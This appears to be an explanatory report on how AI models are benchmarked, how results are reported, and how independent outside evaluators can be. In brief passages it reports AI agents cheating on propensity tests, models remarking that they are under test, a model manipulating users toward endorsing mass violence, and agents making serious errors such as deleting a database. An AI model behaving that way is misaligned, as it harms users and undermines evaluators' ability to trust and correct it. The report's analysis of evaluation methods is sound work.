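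SWE-bench Pro's scores are also suspiciously high. Human reviewers judged 34% of its tasks broken. For 9% of all tasks, the problem they cited most often was lax tests, which let bad fixes through. The other broken tasks made up about 25% of the benchmark, and most were too strict, vague or misleading. If no legitimate solution could pass that 25%, the highest possible score would be about 75%, but the best model scored 80.3%. Either some of those tasks were unfair but still solvable, or the models had been exposed to some of the answers.

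Item-level results can help tell these causes apart because they reveal signs that an average score hides. If every strong model fails a question, the answer key may be wrong. Wei stopped using the Natural Questions dataset because, when GPT-4's answer was marked wrong, the error was more likely to be in the key. If a model solves a question that should be impossible, it has probably seen the answer.

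### Does the test measure what its name promises?

Even a benchmark with no leaked questions and no errors in its answer key could measure the wrong thing. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) compares general-purpose benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* book that claims to contain everything in the world. The museum has a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. The paper's main examples are ImageNet, which one of its creators called an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE, a collection of language tasks presented as a test of general language understanding.

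Raji and colleagues argue partly from history. Early shared tests covered narrow practical jobs such as transcribing speech, so people could ask whether the test matched the job. "Understanding language" has no clear boundary, so nobody can say what a fair sample of it would be, and benchmark makers tend to use whatever data they have. Raji and colleagues accept that such benchmarks are useful, but object to treating a high score as progress towards general abilities.

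Their position paper is built around two cases. Later reviews counted how common the problems are. Bean's team of 29 reviewers examined 445 papers and found that 78% defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 53% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. One of the team's examples is AIME, a maths exam whose questions use convenient numbers because students sit it without calculators. A model could do well on it and still struggle with larger numbers. The counts involve a lot of judgement. When two reviewers read the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 after correcting for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

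Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 170 of them (81%) tested only for known risks and 166 (79%) relied mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harms. To show why a refusal rate is a poor guide to risk, they propose this adjustment:

expected frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests in that category

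Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, these categories made up 0.05% and 5.93% of requests. By the formula, the model would comply with a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and with a sexual one about once in 110. The paper's table implies about once in 830 for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. The adjustment also leaves out severity, and one bad answer about self-harm could matter more than hundreds of explicit stories.

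Both reviews looked at how the benchmarks were designed. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks both measure bias, models that rank high on one should usually rank high on the other, and the two rankings should be more similar to each other than to the ranking from a test of something else.

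Capability benchmarks tended to rank models similarly whatever their subject, so tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning may be measuring much the same thing. Safety benchmarks often ranked models differently even when they shared a subject, and the rankings from two tests of bias, or two tests of refusal, were sometimes unrelated. In one analysis, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject.

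The clearest case is BBQ, a test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the text. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. This matters because companies often report BBQ accuracy as the only bias result for a new model.

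Weak agreement doesn't prove that a test is bad. "Bias" may cover several unrelated things, and Desai and colleagues had to decide for themselves how to group the benchmarks because many papers were vague about what they measured. Some tests also worked as intended. Models that scored well on refusing harmful requests tended to score badly on over-refusal tests, which penalise models for refusing harmless ones.

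### Rankings may hold up when scores don't

Hardt accepts nearly all of the critics' objections, including that benchmarks encourage gaming and reinforce biases. He argues that benchmarks still drove progress because they mainly gave researchers a ranking of models, and rankings carry over to new data much better than scores do.

Most of the evidence comes from image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) compares models on the original ImageNet test and on a new one with the same categories and source of pictures. Accuracy was 11–14% lower on the new test, but the models' ranking changed little. On one version of the new test, each of the 13 best models moved by at most one place.

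In a more extreme test, *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a collection the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 pictures, but otherwise as different as they could make it. They excluded ImageNet's categories and had software choose pictures from the web by their captions, which made the labels much less reliable. They then trained nine well-known model designs on it from scratch. The designs ranked in the same order by accuracy as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best design was about one and a half times as accurate as the oldest on both.

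Wrong labels may distort rankings less than one would expect. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites an estimate that about 20% of ImageNet's pictures have more than one plausible label. Suppose 10% of the answers to a yes/no test are wrong at random. A model that is right 80% of the time will score 74%, and one that is right 70% of the time will score 66%. Both scores are too low, but the better model still ranks first. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that unreliable labels need not prevent reliable comparisons. The faults in SWE-bench Verified were more harmful because they didn't affect all models equally. A model that remembered the original fix could pass where others failed.

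The nine designs also covered about a decade of progress, so many of the gaps between them were large. Two models released in the same month are much harder to rank.

Hardt accepts that language models threaten rankings too, because each company trains on different data. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) distinguish contamination from "training on the test task", which means including training data relevant to the kind of task being tested. They don't consider this cheating, but it makes comparisons misleading, just as cramming for an exam can put a weaker student ahead of a stronger one.

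Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tried giving every model the same preparation. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how far the rankings agreed, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

With ordinary testing, the average was 0.52. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks therefore put a given pair of models in the same order 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After each model had trained on material from the benchmark, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on 88% of model pairs. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

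None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Outsiders also often can't retrain a company's private model. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports similar improvements using a single example instead of a training set, but that method also changes the model. Both methods show how good a model could become with preparation. This is useful to someone who plans to adapt a model, and perhaps to an evaluator who worries that others will, but it doesn't describe the model the public is using.

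Hardt's reply helps a researcher who needs a ranking to choose between two methods. It is less useful to a company deciding whether to release a model, because the company needs to know how dangerous the model is, not just whether another is worse. Salaudeen and Hardt warn against extending their result to scores. Their evidence also comes from capability tests, while Desai and colleagues found that rankings on safety tests often conflict. The two tests of cheating by AI agents should therefore be treated with caution, even though their results agreed for several models.

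### Who controls the leaderboard

Rankings also depend on who may enter and how often. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. Wei likes the breadth of such tests but notes that nobody is sure how much style counts compared with correctness.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues accused the site of favouring large companies. They found that a few companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result, and that Meta had tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. They also estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about 20% of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Companies can train on this data to make their models appeal more to the site's voters.

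The operators disputed parts of the analysis, saying that any developer could submit models for testing and that it was not unfair if some chose to submit more than others. This is a better answer to the charge of favouritism than to the statistical problem. If a company tests 27 equally good versions, and luck typically moves a rating by 10 points, the top-rated one will on average look about 20 points better than it is. This inflation disappears if the site rates the released model only on new votes. But if the versions really differ, the company has still found the one that voters like most, which may not be the most capable.

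The dispute over FrontierMath was about ownership. Epoch AI announced this set of very hard, unpublished maths problems in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of them, compared with around 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and later confirmed that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this.

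Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier. It also said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some back as a check. There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025, but it differed from the earlier version and probably used less computing power. The test had been kept off the internet, but its main customer, OpenAI, had access that other developers did not.

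### Keeping the questions secret

A private test set is the most direct protection against contamination, but outsiders can't check the answers. People found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks and tests were public. If a secret benchmark had the same share of faulty tasks, only its owners could find them. Wei notes that secrecy also makes a test harder to use. He favours a compromise suggested by the computer scientist Chris Manning, which is to split a benchmark into a public part and a private part. A model that does much better on the public part has probably seen the public questions. The comparison only works if the two parts are equally difficult.

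Regularly replacing the questions sacrifices less openness, because the organisers can publish the old ones afterwards. But it takes continual work, and scores from different years are no longer comparable unless someone reruns old models on the new questions, as the developers of SMART did at TREC. Hardt's group also proved that progress can stall after a few rounds when new questions are chosen specifically to make the current models fail.

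A neutral body can keep the questions secret without giving any developer an advantage. NIST (2026) describes a new programme of this kind, AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which the agency launched in July. It has two tracks:

- Data providers submit an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, along with a meaningful task to perform on it. In return they learn how well leading models do the task.
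- Model providers submit models, and learn how they compare with others on the same data and measures.

NIST runs the tests in a closed environment, so model developers never get the data. It plans to publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives each score with a measure of uncertainty. MeriTalk reports that the first tests are for models that handle images as well as text, and cover quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE began with three tests and results from one model. It is meant to grow in four phases to hundreds of tasks, and eventually to handle some sensitive government data that could never appear in a public benchmark.

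This would avoid the main problem with FrontierMath, as long as the data providers are not also competing developers. It would do less to catch wrong answer keys, because researchers outside NIST won't be able to look for faults as they did with SWE-bench Pro. The programme's overview also does not describe how NIST will check the answers that data providers supply.

Participation in AITE is voluntary, and NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. Wei says researchers adopt benchmarks that are easy to run. With AITE, they have to wait in a queue for a result they could get from a public benchmark the same afternoon.

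## What should an evaluation report contain, and what do reports contain now?

Suppose two models answer the same 500 questions, and the first gets 80% right and the second 83%. A company choosing between them wants to know whether the second model is better or just got lucky with the questions. It can't tell from the two averages alone, but it may be able to tell from the models' results on each question.

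### Is 83% better than 80%?

A reader who has only the averages can estimate how much each score would move if the test had used a different set of similar questions. The usual measure of this is the standard error (SE). For a score s on n questions marked right or wrong:

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

This gives about 1.8 percentage points for the first model and 1.7 for the second. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

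SE of the gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂²) ≈ 2.5 points

The 3-point gap is therefore about 1.2 standard errors. Researchers usually want at least 1.96, because two equally good models would differ by that much or more only one time in 20. The second model's higher score may just be due to chance.

Now suppose the evaluator also publishes the item-level results:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
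|---|---|---|
| First model right | 77% (385 questions) | 3% (15 questions) |
| First model wrong | 6% (30 questions) | 14% (70 questions) |

The models differ on only 45 questions, and the second wins 30 of them. Let b be the share of questions that only the second model got right, and c the share that only the first got right:

SE of the paired gap = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n) = √((0.06 + 0.03 − 0.03²) / 500) ≈ 1.3 points

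The same 3-point gap is now about 2.2 standard errors. Its 95% confidence interval, which is the gap plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points. Calculated from the averages alone, the interval runs from −1.8 to 7.8. An evaluator who published only averages would need about 1,700 questions to estimate the gap as precisely.

Other sciences have used these methods for a long time. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought them together for language models, after finding that research on evaluations had largely ignored them. His version of the paired formula also works for tests that give partial credit:

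SE of the paired gap = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two models' scores on individual questions. If the models tend to score low on the same questions, r is high and pairing greatly reduces the standard error. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for leading models on popular tests. In the example above, r is about 0.7. If it were 0.3, the 3-point gap would be only 1.5 standard errors, and the company still couldn't be confident in its choice.

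Miller also recommends working out in advance whether a test is big enough. If the second model really is 3 points better and r is 0.7, a 500-question test will show a significant difference only about 60% of the time. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 800 questions.

### When the simple formula is wrong

These formulas assume that every question is a separate draw from a large pool of possible questions. Many tests break this rule. MGSM, for example, has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 maths problems in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in one language will often fail in the others too, so ten translations tell an evaluator less than ten different problems would. Miller's correction adds a term for related questions:

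SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum covers every pair of questions in the same group, counted in both orders, and s̄ is the average score. When Miller applied the correction to Anthropic's models, the standard error on MGSM rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, it tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. If the 500 questions in the example came in groups that doubled the standard error, the paired gap would fall to 1.1 standard errors. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was a rare early case of a developer publishing confidence intervals, but Miller thinks the intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because the questions in those tests come in groups.

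Models also give different answers to the same question when asked again. Evaluators can reduce this noise by asking each question several times and averaging the scores. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can never cut it by more than two-thirds in this example, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

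Miller advises against trying to save compute by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. On a true/false test, a question the model would get right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a question it would get right 40% of the time becomes one it always gets wrong. This turns the noise in its answers into differences between questions, which repeating the test can't reduce. The average score can also shift.

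Small benchmarks need different methods for calculating confidence intervals. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position* that the standard formula works for benchmarks with thousands of questions but not for those with fewer than a few hundred. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in the physics benchmark TheoPhysEval. The standard formula gives a confidence interval of 94% to 102%, even though a score can't exceed 100%. A method designed for small samples gives roughly 90% to just under 100%. NIST has since proposed a more elaborate statistical model, which often gave more precise estimates than current techniques when NIST tried it on results from 22 AI models.

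Even correct error bars can mislead readers. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (statsforevals) reports that AI companies' charts very commonly show one standard error either side of the score. Such a bar has about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but readers assume it almost certainly does. If the second model in the example had scored 84%, the two models' bars wouldn't touch, even though a comparison of their averages would put the difference at only 1.6 times its standard error.

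### A shared format for results

A reader can do the paired calculation only if both models' item-level results are public and can be matched question by question. The EvalEval Coalition, whose members come from universities, companies and nonprofits, is trying to make this routine. Its project Every Eval Ever, launched in February 2026, is a shared format for evaluation results and a public repository of them. In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) count 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks in the repository, with results that had arrived in 31 formats.

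Each record describes one run of a test. It lists who ran the test, whether they developed the model, which model they used and how they accessed it, the settings, and what the score means. The score needs explaining because 0.31 is good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on most coding tests. An optional second file holds each question, answer and mark or, for an agent, its full sequence of actions.

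Converters translate the logs of Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's harness automatically, so evaluators don't have to fill in a form. If nobody recorded a setting, it stays blank in the record rather than being guessed. When two results conflict, the repository keeps both. Readers can see, for example, that LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores came from different software.

Batzner and colleagues give an example of how a missing detail can cause a serious mistake. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

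perplexity = e^(total prediction error / number of units)

Some programs calculate perplexity per word, and others calculate it per token, which is often shorter than a word. For the same predictions, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. Researchers use perplexity to check how much compressing a model damages it. If they compared the original model's per-token figure with the compressed model's per-word figure, they would wrongly conclude that compression had done serious damage.

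Reports on agents should include cost and speed as well as accuracy. On the CocoaBench benchmark, GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in the Codex and OpenClaw harnesses, but it was cheaper and faster in Codex.

The format can't supply information that nobody published. In the repository, 98% of results lack the name of the platform that ran the model, even though the same model can give different answers on different platforms. Batzner and colleagues also acknowledge that the format only partly covers tests with images, user votes, and groups of agents working together.

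### What public reports leave out

The coalition's second project, Evaluation Cards, followed later that year. It combines the results in Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and models, and shows readers what information is missing. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) based its contents on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff.

Evaluation Cards places each score in a five-level hierarchy: a family of related benchmarks, a composite that combines several benchmarks, a single benchmark, a split (one part of that benchmark), and a metric (the scoring rule). Suppose a company says that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH". A reader can trace this score to the MATH family, a collection run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, a 500-question version called MATH-500, its advanced section, and simple accuracy. Without this information, someone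 might compare the score with another model's result on the full benchmark.

Each result also carries four signals, or warnings about particular weaknesses. Reuel and colleagues calculated them for about 102,000 public results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks:

| Signal | What a reader wants to know | What the public results show |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Could someone else rerun the test? | 96.5% lack at least one basic setting |
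| Completeness | Is there enough documentation to interpret the score? | The median benchmark has 10.7% of the desired information |
| Provenance | Who reported the score, and what are the benchmark's known risks? | For 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a result |
| Comparability | Do separate reports agree, and did they use the same set-up? | Scores differ by more than 5% in 94 of 181 comparable groups |

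Basic settings are missing most often from agent results, none of which include the test plan or the limits on the agent, such as how long it could run. Developers also report fewer of these settings than outsiders do. For 180 model-benchmark pairs with results from both, the developers' records contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of them on average.

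These figures are probably a better guide to what a reader can find easily than to what evaluators have written down. A setting mentioned in a paper's appendix presumably counts as missing if the person who entered the score didn't copy it. The 10.7% needs particular caution. It equals three of the 28 pieces of information that Reuel and colleagues looked for, and two of those, the score and its type, are always present. Much of the rest comes from automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, which only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had. The median benchmark could therefore do badly even if a paper documents it thoroughly.

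The comparability figure also makes the problem look worse than it is. It covers only the 181 groups of results in which different organisations reported the same metric. Of all pairs with more than one reporter, 7.2% showed a gap of more than 5%, presumably because many of the reports used different metrics and could not be compared. The 5% threshold does not account for chance. On a 50-question test, a net change of three answers between runs is enough to cross it.

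Reuel and colleagues don't give grades or set a pass mark. Researchers can see which settings are missing, while officials get a summary that describes the same gap in plain words, such as that nobody has documented how the evaluator prompted the model. Most of the interview feedback was positive, and one policy specialist said the site saved a huge amount of time. But the coalition has not yet systematically tested whether the cards help people make better decisions.

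### What official guidance asks for

The main American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until the end of March. The guidance is voluntary and meant mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI. The Network's July guidance still linked to the draft, and there seems to be no final version.

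The draft's three parts cover choosing a test, running it and reporting the results. On reporting, it asks evaluators to:

- estimate uncertainty from both the choice of questions and the randomness of the model's answers
- share the details of the test, and consider publishing item-level results along with the averages
- limit their claims to what the evidence supports

It also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

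Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft as a good foundation that focuses too much on average accuracy. It draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 leading models. The same agent often succeeded at a task on one run and failed on the next, and newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable.

Suppose two agents each complete 70% of tasks. One always completes the same seven out of ten, while the other has a 70% chance on every task. If a company needs an agent to complete a randomly chosen task five times in a row, the first agent has a 70% chance of success and the second has a 17% chance. The company can also learn which tasks not to give the first agent, whereas the second could fail on any task. The Princeton researchers therefore want evaluators to run each task several times (they used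 five) and report how much the results for each task vary. They also want reports to distinguish harmless failures from serious ones, such as deleting a company's database.

NIST also runs a consortium that more than 280 organisations originally joined. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, widened its aims from safety to include innovation and adoption, and gave it six task groups. One of them is writing standard templates for describing datasets, models and tests. In July NIST published *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a "zero draft", or early text, that it hopes private standards bodies will develop into a formal standard. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that an executive order has since told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".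 The article uses the new names NIST SI Consortium and CAISSI (formerly CAISI).

The international guidance comes from a network of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of practices they agreed on two months later, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). They completed their first full guidance document in July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul.

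The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* is mainly for third-party evaluators running existing tests. It asks them to state, before they start, the purpose of a test and exactly what it measures. It also asks them to keep full logs and record the model's version, the company that served it, the version of the test code and all settings, including whether the model's safeguards were on. Under its guidance, reports should include standard errors or confidence intervals. If a model's output mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report this and discuss how it may affect the results.

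Some of the advice concerns elicitation, where evaluators often try many prompts to get the best out of a model. If they choose the prompt that does best on the test questions, the final score will be too high. The Network therefore suggests using 70–80% of the questions to develop the prompts and keeping the other 20–30% for the final score. On a small test, avoiding the bias in this way may make the score imprecise. A 500-question test would have only 100 to 150 questions left for the final score, and the paired gap in the opening example would fall from 2.2 standard errors to between 1.0 and 1.2. The Network says that the percentages are only a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of questions matters more.

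The document does not cover propensity tests, agent tests or the interpretation of results, although it says many of its practices also apply to agents. It also leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, and advice on building new tests. These omissions are understandable in a first document that ten governments had to agree on, when other groups have published advice on agents, but they include much of what matters most for safety. The two tests that gave very different cheating rates for GPT-6 Astra were both propensity tests of agents, and this guidance would give an evaluator little help in reconciling them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will pay particular attention to agents next.

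### When different groups run the same test

The Network has also run joint tests to find out whether its members get the same results. In the first, announced in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and its tendency to make up facts that were not in a text it was given. They reported that small differences in method could affect the results. A 2025 exercise tested agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The participants again concentrated on problems of method rather than the models' scores.

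Batzner and colleagues show in more detail how such differences arise. They reran three models on 14 of HELM's benchmarks and compared their marks with the official ones question by question. They couldn't do this for one benchmark because, although they had followed the same instructions, a change in the order of the data meant that the two runs used different examples. On a reasoning test, the official records for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, all marked zero, while the rerun produced real answers and a low score above zero. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed, which is roughly what would be expected given the randomness in the models' answers.

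These differences have three causes: a change in the data, a technical failure and chance. Anyone who saw only the averages might have attributed them all to chance. Even with the item-level results, Batzner and colleagues couldn't always find the cause, because some records did not show how the evaluator had run the model.

### How much should evaluators publish?

Openness has two main drawbacks. Details of a dangerous-capability test could help someone build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards, and published questions could end up in models' training data, a problem known as contamination.

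The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends maximum transparency by default in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, one of a series of posts by members of the AAIMES Network. It says evaluators should at least publish the test's purpose and method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and other limits of the results, and any conflict of interest. They should withhold datasets with dangerous content, methods of getting around safeguards, and a large share of the test questions. For dangerous datasets, they can still explain how they made and checked the questions, and perhaps publish invented examples.

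The post also suggests three levels of access. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as government institutes, can see more sensitive material under suitable controls. Developers may get full details of their models' weaknesses so they can fix them.

The Princeton researchers, however, argue that people need to see transcripts to judge whether an agent is safe. In transcripts from a customer-service test, they found that the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds, which the final scores did not show. Public tasks also let outsiders find faults, as they did with SWE-bench Verified.

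Secrecy can also protect the evaluator or the developer from embarrassment. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that companies have strong incentives to influence how auditors report on them, and cites evidence of this from other industries. A company could describe almost any awkward detail as too dangerous to publish. The middle level of access is the best safeguard against this, provided someone at the trusted body has time to read the material and is free to say publicly that a report is misleading.

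The conflict is smaller for statistics than for test content. The paired calculation at the start of this section needs only a list of question numbers, with a right or wrong mark for each model. An evaluator could publish that list for a test on biological weapons without revealing any questions. Readers could then judge whether one model was really ahead of another, though not whether the answer key was correct. Evaluators have little reason to withhold the list, even when the questions have to stay secret.

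An example in the Canadian post shows why the list would be useful. Two models score 83 and 87 out of 100, and the post says that if their confidence intervals overlap, there may be no statistical reason to think one is better. This is true if the reader has only the averages. But in the 500-question example, the intervals also overlap (76.5% to 83.5%, and 79.7% to 86.3%), and the item-level results still favour the second model.

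### Why would anyone follow these rules?

Neither the NIST draft nor the Network's guidance is binding. AEF-1, the standard that several evaluators have adopted, covers their working conditions rather than what their reports contain. People therefore need some other reason to report properly.

The closest thing to a legal reason for fuller reporting is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Network notes that the code requires evaluations of the most serious risks to show internal validity, external validity (that the results hold in real conditions) and reproducibility. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they are complying with the EU's AI Act. An evaluation reported with as few settings as most public results would have trouble meeting the reproducibility requirement.

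Academic conferences can also push authors to report uncertainty. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist on which authors have to say whether the experiments behind their main claims have error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests. They should also say what kind of variation the error bars represent and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. But AI companies often announce scores in blog posts and on their own web pages, which don't go through conference review. AI also has no equivalent of the medical journals that refuse to publish trials unless the researchers registered them in advance.

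Large customers may have more influence on companies. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* describes a partnership between NIST and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the US government, to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies. The GSA has also drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys. The clause would not by itself improve what companies publish, but a checklist that required item-level results could, if agencies refused to buy systems without them.

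The EvalEval Coalition relies mostly on reputation to encourage fuller reporting. Its guide for developers warns that careful readers will give little weight to scores that only the developer has reported. Developers who contribute results can have them shown on their model's Hugging Face page, with a link to the full record. It is unclear whether this will work. Reuel and colleagues say evaluators have not widely adopted earlier forms and checklists, partly because filling them in takes effort. A company with a high score may also lose little by leaving out the settings, since many readers look only at the number.

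Better software has removed most of the effort of reporting. Inspect can calculate standard errors, and its logs convert automatically into Every Eval Ever records. A company that already uses Inspect could report far more than most developers do now with almost no extra work. It may have good reasons to withhold some of the questions or transcripts, but those reasons hardly apply to the temperature or the output length limit. The developers' records that Reuel and colleagues examined contained neither setting.

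## Who pays for outside evaluation, and how independent can it be?

An outside evaluator can publish the settings and failures that a developer leaves out of its own report. But it needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before release and funding for its staff. Depending on others for access or money can affect what it finds and what it says in public.

### Where the money comes from

Many of the best-known evaluators are nonprofits funded by donations. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, issued a call for proposals, offering grants of $200,000 to $5 million, because it thought capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, raised about $38 million for METR and the research institute RAND to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious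 Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million.

Donations have since grown fast. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) compares this with METR's total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Per month, that is a tenfold rise, but METR's income has probably grown by less, because donors can spread a commitment over several years. For example, METR announced the $17 million from the Audacious Project in October 2024, but its contributions from all donors that year were less than that.

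Governments also pay. AISI helps fund METR, and METR has a small contract to advise the EU's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Private donors pay for some of the work the AI Office needs. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs donations, says the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its safety standards. It describes grants of $500,000 to FAR.AI and $200,000 to Apart Research, two nonprofits that test whether models manipulate people. FAR.AI had earlier found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, though it refused the same request when a user made it directly. According to Founders Pledge, Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

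AI companies pay for evaluation through shared funds as well as fees. The AI Safety Fund, which several of them set up with philanthropists in 2023, started with more than $10 million. Other evaluators sell their services, as Gray Swan does, or raise money from investors. Pulse 2.0 reports that Vals AI, which tests models on professional tasks, raised $40 million in August 2026 at a valuation of $400 million. Its revenue had grown eightfold compared with all of 2025, and CNBC reports that its staff grew from eight to about 30 during the year. In *Series A*, Krishnan (2026) justifies the company's expansion by arguing that people have invested trillions in generating intelligence and comparatively little in measuring it. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the funding round. It also invests in AI developers, so it may care how particular models rank.

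Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, list several ways money can compromise an assessor without any fraud. The assessor may depend on repeat contracts from one company. Staff who used to work for a developer may still own shares they can't yet sell, and others may hope to work there later. Koivula and Tlaie say studies of financial auditing have found that such incentives bias results in management's favour. Their main example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

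### What companies control besides money

An evaluator that takes no fees may still depend heavily on the company it tests. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards against hacking, and that outside testers working for the company had confirmed the final version blocked every serious attack they had verified. But AISI could not properly test that version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). AISI has government funding and plenty of expertise, but it did not have what it needed to run the test.

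Free access to models is another form of dependence. METR states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" (free use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering. If a company cut the allowance, METR would have to pay for its tests or run fewer of them, and with fewer runs it might miss behaviour that appears only occasionally. METR discloses the arrangement, but a disclosure policy that covered only cash would not require it to.

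A company can also influence a report by deciding which facts it may contain. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and examined evidence that the companies had not published. The companies decided which of this evidence METR could disclose, but they had no editorial control. Suppose METR had seen six reassuring and four worrying pieces of evidence about how well a company controls its agents, and the company let it disclose all the reassuring pieces but only one of the worrying ones. Readers would see six reassuring pieces and one worrying one, even if METR wrote every word of the report. Evaluators can limit this problem by stating how much evidence the company withheld and whether it would change their conclusions.

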